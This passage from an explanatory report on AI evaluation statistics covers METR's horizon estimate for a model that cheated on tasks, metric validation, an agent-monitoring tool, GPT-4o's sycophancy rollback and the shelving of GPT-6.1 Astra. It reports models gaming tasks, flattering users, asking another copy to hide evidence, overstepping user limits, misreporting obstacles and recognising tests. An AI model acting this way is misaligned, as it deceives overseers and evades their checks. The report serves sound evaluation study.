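The rule for counting cheating runs can also decide whether a model passes. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model's horizon exceeds 100 hours, and applies the three-outcome test from AusClinBench to Sol. If cheating counts as failure, the whole interval lies below 100 hours and Sol needs no new safeguards. If the developer discards the cheating runs, the result is inconclusive. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is far above 100 hours.

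The way cheating is counted also affects comparisons between models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Under the standard rule, Sol looks about equal to Opus 4.6. Counting Sol's cheating as success would put its estimate at more than four times the upper end of that interval. A fair comparison would have to count any cheating by Opus 4.6 in the same way.

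METR must also find the cheating before it can apply any of these rules. It flags suspicious runs by hand, with language models and with keyword searches, and several people then review them. An undetected exploit counts as a success under all three rules. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### Too few long tasks

In a March note on its analysis methods, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. It had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. Its intervals allow for this uncertainty, and other reasonable choices in the analysis generally gave results inside them. The treatment of Sol's cheating was an exception, since it could raise the estimate to 270 hours, almost seven times the upper end of the standard interval.

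METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, so that the horizon falls between them. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Discarding Sol's cheating runs removed more of that evidence. The resulting upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is at least 380 times as long as any task METR used, because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. METR warns that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

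METR (2026) reported in January that the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If they all took the same time, and a model always solved about half of them and always failed the rest, repeated runs would add no information, and the Wilson interval for the success rate would run from about 33% to 67%. By the formula above, the longest horizon compatible with that interval is four times the shortest if β is 1, and 16 times if β is 0.5. With four times as many tasks, these ratios would fall to about two and four.

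METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest. If all those estimates were twice as long as they should be, resampling the tasks would not reveal the error.

### What METR concluded about risk

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also believed Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

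This evidence is weaker than a successful measurement would have been. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores for its own model, and a past trend cannot show whether a particular model has departed from it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

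METR mostly tested what Sol could do, not whether it would misuse its abilities. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported overt misbehaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. But the reported incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR warned that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection.

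### Later estimates and other kinds of work

METR adds a horizon to its public chart only when it has an estimate it is confident in, and in early September the chart still did not include Sol. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week.

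Longer tasks help with the upper limit, but the horizon still depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably a few hours at most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. Part of the gap may arise because the people METR hires to time the tasks are new to each one, and an employee who knows the project would usually be faster.

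An evaluator can allow for such uncertainty by reporting a range wider than the statistical interval. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how METR did this in a November report on Anthropic. The company's own index showed that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR put the increase at about twofold but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. However, readers have to trust a range based on judgement, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

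### Five requirements for promoting a metric

Before an evaluator bases any decision on a metric, other people need a way to check it. The AGI Company's *Validation protocol*, a small company's own account of how it judges its automated scorers, lists five requirements for moving a metric from "provisional" to "calibrated". A metric must meet each requirement before it can advance to the next.

1. At least two people label the same examples independently, using the same instructions.
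2. The metric beats trivial alternatives, such as always giving the most common answer or scoring by length.
3. The evaluator tests it on data that nobody has used, or even seen, while choosing prompts, thresholds or models.
4. Its agreement with people clears a threshold based on what the score will decide and what each kind of error costs.
5. Every published figure has an interval, with a statement of what that interval resamples.

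Comparing a judge model with one person's scores is not enough to show whether the model or the instructions cause the disagreements. Suppose the model agrees with one annotator on 80% of transcripts. If a second annotator agrees with the first on only 81%, the instructions are probably ambiguous and a better model would hardly help. If the two annotators agree on 98%, the problem is the judge model. The 80% may also be a poor result. If the first annotator marked 90% of the transcripts as acceptable, a program that always answered "acceptable" would agree with that annotator more often than the judge model does.

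The second annotator has to work without seeing the first one's answers and must label hard cases, like the disputed surgical videos, as well as easy ones.

None of the company's own metrics can currently meet the protocol. They fail the first requirement because the company has no second annotator, and they would fail the third because it has no unopened test set. The company calls calibrated status "unreachable today" and says using a more capable AI model as the scorer would not change this.

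The protocol's fixed order is questionable, because a scorer that does worse than a length count on one person's labels already has a problem before a second person labels anything. The protocol also does not say how many annotators are enough or how often to replace the test set. Its fifth requirement still helps readers interpret METR's result. An interval of 5 to 40 hours is more informative to a reader who knows that it accounts for the choice of tasks and counts every detected cheating run as a failure. The first requirement would also help, because if two reviewers independently judged each suspicious run, their disagreements would show how much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of cheating.

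### A narrow interval from simulated agents

AnankeLabs, another small organisation describing its own product, reports a much narrower interval for KAIROS, a tool that checks the actions an AI agent proposes. KAIROS gives each action six scores for the state of the controls around the agent, such as whether a human reviewer is available and how complete the logs are. It flags the action if the lowest is below 0.20.

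AnankeLabs simulated 86,400 permitted actions by four types of agent. A third came from quiet work, a third from busier work and a third from "near misses", which were risky but still permitted. The main result leaves out the near misses, as AnankeLabs had planned. KAIROS flagged 2,042 of the other 57,600 actions, or 3.55%, with a 95% interval of 3.40% to 3.70%.

| Type of agent | Quiet | Busier | Near miss |
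|---|---|---|---|
| Document work | 0.04% | 1.31% | 55.69% |
| Coding and operations | 0.11% | 10.71% | 82.49% |
| Customer service | 0.10% | 9.01% | 75.68% |
| Browser and computer use | 0.06% | 7.03% | 77.90% |

The pooled interval doesn't describe any of the eight groups behind it, because each group's flag rate is either at most 1.31% or at least 7.03%. The average of 3.55% applies only to a customer whose agents do equal amounts of each kind of work. If the four types of agent were equally common, the rate would be about 0.8% with 10% of the work of the busier kind, and 6.3% with 90%. Including the near misses in the same proportion as in the simulation would raise the rate to about 27%.

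The interval is narrow because it treats the 57,600 actions as the sample and the eight groups as fixed. Treating the groups as a random sample of the kinds of work agents do would widen the interval to about 0 to 7.4%.

Even that wider interval would describe only the simulation. The whole run took 99 seconds, so AnankeLabs could simulate 100 times as many actions in less than three hours. That would narrow the interval to 3.53–3.56% without revealing anything more about real agents. Rerunning the program with the same starting number reproduces the results exactly, but this confirms only that the program is consistent.

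The uncertainty lies in the 144 score distributions that AnankeLabs put into the simulation. It rates its evidence as moderate for 26% of them, weak for 47% and strong for none. It made up the other 27% because no public source reports the quantities involved. The flag rate depends on the six control scores, for which AnankeLabs acknowledges it has no real measurements. The rate is also sensitive to the lowest values of those scores, and lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 reduces it from 3.55% to 0.33%.

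AnankeLabs discloses these limits and is asking companies for 30 to 90 days of records from a working agent. Those records would need to include confirmed failures, because the simulation has none and so cannot show how many KAIROS would miss. As with the surgical threshold, showing with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of failures would take at least 59 independent failures, in this case from real agents.

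## How failing systems pass release tests

A developer may discover only after a release what its tests missed, as OpenAI did in 2025. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

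### The tests that GPT-4o passed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before launching the update. Offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, especially on behaviour. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update.

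Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and others were more concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured deception and invented facts mainly to track progress, so even a sycophancy score might not have stopped the update.

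The numbers were favourable, but testers had doubts. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test may have favoured the sycophantic version. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating. Training a model to win approval will probably raise its score on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. The AUC of an approval metric is 0.5 if the acceptable and failing versions score alike, and below 0.5 if users prefer the failing version.

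A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose 52% of users preferred the new version. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from 49% to 55%, which leaves some doubt about whether most users preferred it. With 100,000, it would narrow to 51.7% to 52.3%, and the case for launching a sycophantic model would look stronger.

OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that each looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing changes separately cannot reveal a problem that arises only when they are combined.

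After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or the testers' judgement. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many good updates a tester veto would stop.

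### A lead of 2.1 points on 840 prompts

Even when a metric measures the right thing, a developer can promote a model because of a score difference that chance could explain. In *We shipped a model on a 2-point eval win. It was noise*, Chen describes a company test of 840 pass-or-fail business tasks. A fine-tuned model passed 73.4% and the existing one 71.3%. Chen's team moved the new model to staging, the last step before real use, and began the paperwork for a rollout.

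The Wilson intervals run from 70.3% to 76.3% for the new model and from 68.1% to 74.3% for the old one. They overlap for most of their length, so the overlap rule would have stopped the promotion. In an unpaired test, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.734 × 0.266/840 + 0.713 × 0.287/840) ≈ 0.0218

or 2.18 percentage points. The z value is 2.1/2.18 ≈ 0.96, and the p-value is about 0.34.

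Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test can be more precise. Two weeks later, Chen resampled the prompts 10,000 times, keeping the two models' results on each prompt together. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.4 to 4.6 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, a z of about 1.65 and a p-value of about 0.10. Pairing therefore improved precision as much as nearly tripling the number of prompts would have. The interval also implies that the models disagreed on about 116 prompts, with the new model right on roughly 67 and the old one on roughly 49.

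Chen concludes that the new model "was not better", but the data don't show that either. They are compatible with a gain of 4.6 points and would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point. Promoting the model was a poor decision if the team needed proof of an improvement, but defensible if it only needed to avoid a large loss on this metric.

The team now promotes a model only if the paired interval excludes zero or a McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.05. It also runs every candidate three times, and if the pass rates spread by more than a point at temperature 0, where a model's output should hardly vary, it looks for a fault. One such check found a software bug that cut off long answers and failed 11 prompts on some runs. Eleven prompts are 1.3 points, more than half of the lead that had persuaded the team. (Chen's post also recommends a software product for routing requests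 to models, and its figures have no independent confirmation.)

The 840-prompt interval leaves out some sources of variation. When Fortune (2026) asked about changes to GPT-6 Astra's published test results, an OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points" and attributed it to the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run.

### When one candidate in five is failing

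The share of failing systems among those promoted depends on the share of failing systems among the candidates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are failing, and higher scores are worse. Acceptable candidates have a mean score of 0 and failing ones have a mean of 1. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The developer promotes every candidate that scores below 0.5, the midpoint between the two means.

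The midpoint is half a standard deviation from each average, so 31% of failing candidates and 69% of acceptable ones pass. Out of 1,000 candidates, the developer promotes 62 failing ones and 553 acceptable ones. The test halves the share of failing systems, from 20% of candidates to 10% of promotions, but also rejects 247 acceptable candidates. With this many candidates, the two groups' confidence intervals would be far apart.

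What happens when a candidate takes the test again depends on where the spread comes from. If it is all run-to-run noise, every failing candidate has a true score of 1 and passes about three runs in ten by luck. A developer who allows up to five attempts and accepts the first pass promotes a failing candidate with probability

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

Almost every acceptable candidate also passes, so unacceptable candidates now make up 17% of promotions. The test is nearly useless, since promoting every candidate would raise that share only to 20%.

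Averaging the runs instead makes a failing candidate less likely to pass. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, and a failing candidate passes only about 6% of the time. The developer must still include every run in the average. The table shows how often a failing candidate passes under four ways of using repeated runs.

| Procedure | Runs used | Chance that a failing candidate passes |
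|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 31% |
| Up to five single runs, first pass accepted | up to 5 | 84% |
| Average of ten runs | 10 | 6% |
| Up to five ten-run averages, first pass accepted | up to 50 | 25% |
| Average of fifty runs | 50 | 0.02% |

Developers can retry a test without meaning to cheat. A team that gets a bad result may suspect a bug, find one and run the test again. Chen's truncation bug shows that such suspicions can be right. But a team that looks for bugs only after a bad result gives failing candidates extra chances and misses the bugs that let them pass.

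As in the 62-case example, averaging repeated runs does not help if the spread in scores comes entirely from real differences between systems, because 31% of failing systems then always score below 0.5 and pass. If half of the variance comes from these differences and half from run-to-run noise, averaging ten runs lowers the pass rate from 31% to 25%, and no number of runs can bring it below 24%. The developer needs a better metric, or a second one that detects different failures. Training new variants can also let a failing system pass. If five variants share a failure and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is again 84%, the same problem as choosing the best of many models.

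A developer can run several known failing systems several times each to find out whether the spread comes mostly from noise or from differences between systems. If one system's runs vary as much as runs from different systems, the spread is mostly noise.

### Setting the threshold from costs

As in the surgical example, the cheapest threshold depends on how common failing candidates are and how much each error costs. Let q be the share of candidates that are failing, and R the cost of promoting a failing candidate divided by the cost of rejecting an acceptable one. When both groups are normal with standard deviation σ and their averages are Δ apart, the condition used there becomes

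threshold = midpoint − (σ²/Δ) × ln(R × q/(1 − q))

When the share of failing candidates, q, is one in five, q/(1 − q) is 1/4. The midpoint threshold then minimizes expected loss only if a false promotion is exactly four times as bad as a wrong rejection.

| Cost ratio R | Threshold | Failing candidates that pass | Acceptable candidates that pass | False share of promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
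| 1 | 1.89 | 81% | 97% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 31% | 69% | 10% |
| 20 | −1.11 | 1.7% | 13% | 3% |
| 100 | −2.72 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The same calculation can show that a test is not worth using. If a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong release as a loss of 20 (R = 20), the total loss for 1,000 candidates is about 1,480 with the midpoint as the threshold and about 760 with the best threshold. Rejecting every candidate without testing gives a loss of 800, so a single test run is hardly better. If the spread is run-to-run noise, averaging ten runs and using a threshold of 0.34 reduces the loss to about 190.

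The share of release candidates that are failing (q) and the cost ratio (R) are both hard to obtain. A developer rarely knows q because it confirms a failure only when a test or a user finds one. If q were 5% instead of 20%, the midpoint would be right for an R of 19. The people who estimate R may also have an interest in the release. A developer can at least write down q and R before the test and check whether the decision changes under other plausible values. If it does, the disagreement is about q or R, and more test runs alone may not settle it.

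### An undecided zone

Some candidates score so close to the threshold that either passing or failing them could easily be a mistake. A developer can postpone the decision and examine these candidates more thoroughly, for example by having experts read the transcripts. This is worthwhile when the expected loss from deciding at once is greater than the time and money the examination takes.

If a wrong rejection costs 1, a false promotion costs R, and an examination that always finds the truth costs c, the developer should

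- promote when the probability of failure is below c/R,
- reject when it is above 1 − c,
- examine the candidate otherwise.

With R at 20 and c at 0.2, the developer promotes a candidate if the probability that it is failing is below 1% and rejects it if that probability is above 80%. These thresholds correspond to ten-run average scores of 0.18 and 0.78. About 270 of the 1,000 candidates score between them and are examined. Expected false promotions drop from nearly four to about one, and the total cost, including the examinations, drops from about 190 to about 80.

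On a single run, the same rule would leave almost every candidate undecided, because one run gives too little evidence to promote a candidate at 1% or reject one at 80%. If the examination also makes mistakes, it is less useful, and the undecided zone should be narrower.

An undecided zone between passing and failing scores helps only if the developer gathers new evidence about the candidate and delays its release in the meantime. If the developer reruns the same test until the candidate passes, the zone only gives the candidate more chances to pass. GPT-4o's testers had put the update in something like an undecided zone, but OpenAI had no formal procedure for investigating their impression before the launch.

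### Repeated looks at the data

Running an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first good result raises the error rate, as it did for the AusClinBench pass rule. Stopping early can still save time when the answer is clear, and one way to allow it without raising the error rate is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring a z of 2.41 instead of 1.96 each time keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

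A sequential test lets the developer check the results after every run. At each check, the developer calculates how probable the results so far are for an acceptable candidate, divided by how probable they are for a failing one. In the example with averages of 0 and 1, a run with score x multiplies this ratio by e^(0.5 − x), so the developer can track the ratio's logarithm by adding up 0.5 − x over all runs. The candidate passes when the total reaches 4.6, where the results are about 100 times as probable for an acceptable candidate as for a failing one. It fails when the total falls to −2.3, where they are about ten times as probable for a failing candidate.

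At most 1% of failing candidates can pass and at most 10% of acceptable ones can fail, however often the developer checks the results. The 1% limit holds because the ratio in favour of "acceptable" always has an expected value of 1 for a failing candidate. If more than one failing candidate in 100 reached a ratio of 100, the average would exceed 1.

The test also needs fewer runs than one with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits. It takes an average of nine or ten runs for an acceptable candidate and about six for a failing one, while the fixed test takes 14. The guarantee depends on the runs being independent and on knowing how acceptable and failing candidates score. The developer must also accept a failure as final for that version, because starting again from zero would restore the retry problem.

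### Gating on a lower bound

Many release rules compare a system's average score with a pass mark. A stricter rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the mark, which makes the developer responsible for the uncertainty.

A rule based on the average score makes it easier for a failing system to pass a small test than a large one. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a system's true success rate is 85%. The system will score at least 90% about 40% of the time on a test with 20 cases, but only about 0.1% of the time on one with 500. A developer who wants to release a weak system therefore has a reason to test it as little as possible.

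If a rule requires the 95% lower bound on a system's success rate to be at least 90%, no system can pass with 20 cases, because even a perfect score gives a lower bound of 86%. The shortest test a system can pass has 29 cases, and the system must succeed on all of them. A system with a true success rate of 95% would pass a 500-case test more than 99% of the time, so a developer with a good system has a reason to test more.

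The rule's drawback is that it rejects real improvements when the test is too small. The table shows how often each of three rules would promote a new model, given different true changes in the pass rate. It uses Chen's test, which has a paired standard error of 1.3 points.

| True change (points) | Average change above 0 | Lower bound above 0 | Lower bound above −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6% | 0.02% | 2.5% |
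| −1 | 22% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 35% |
| +2 | 94% | 35% | 88% |
| +4 | 99.9% | 88% | 99.7% |

Chen's old rule was close to the one in the first column, and the new rule is the one in the second. Under the new rule, a model that is really two points better has only a 35% chance of promotion, and the team would need about 2,700 prompts to raise that to 80%. The third column may be the better choice for a routine update that is easy to reverse, but the second is better for a claim of improvement.

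If higher scores on a metric are worse, the developer has to use the upper bound instead of the lower bound. Either bound applies only to the metric measured, so the sycophantic GPT-4o could still have passed a lower-bound rule for user preference.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch and confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference, so holding the model back had a visible downside.

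Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished. But it was worse at staying within the limits users set and at explaining what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests it continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits the user intended.

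OpenAI treated the safety results as a separate condition for release, which is consistent with its promise after the GPT-4o withdrawal to let behaviour block a launch. If it had averaged usefulness and safety into one score, the gains in usefulness might have hidden the decline in safety.

The published evidence is thin. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them. The news accounts give no scores, sample sizes or pass marks, so the two worse results could be due to chance. If OpenAI had run 40 independent evaluations on two equally safe models, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have found the new one worse in two of them on average. Chance is a less likely explanation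 because testers reportedly saw specific actions such as unsafe tool use. And when wrongly releasing a model would do much more harm than delaying it, refusing release can be right even if the deterioration is not statistically significant.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. How much the 0% result shows depends on the number of cases. Zero violations in 100 independent cases would still allow a true rate of 3% at 95% confidence, and zero in 1,000 a rate of 0.3%. The choice of test matters more, because the newer model did worse on another test of staying within scope. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6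 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI said it would look for the cause, keep the same base model and use further training to reward the correct behaviour. This is a legitimate way to try again, because the system changes. But if developers train a model against the tests it failed, it may learn to do well on them without losing the underlying tendency. The next release decision therefore needs tests that were not used in the training.

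OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after it refused to release GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to refuse GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had reduced the fault or become more willing to accept it.

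GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so interprets unchanged scores as a sign of decline. The scores alone cannot confirm this, but the concern is reasonable. If a failing model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, neither more runs nor a stricter confidence bound will expose it.
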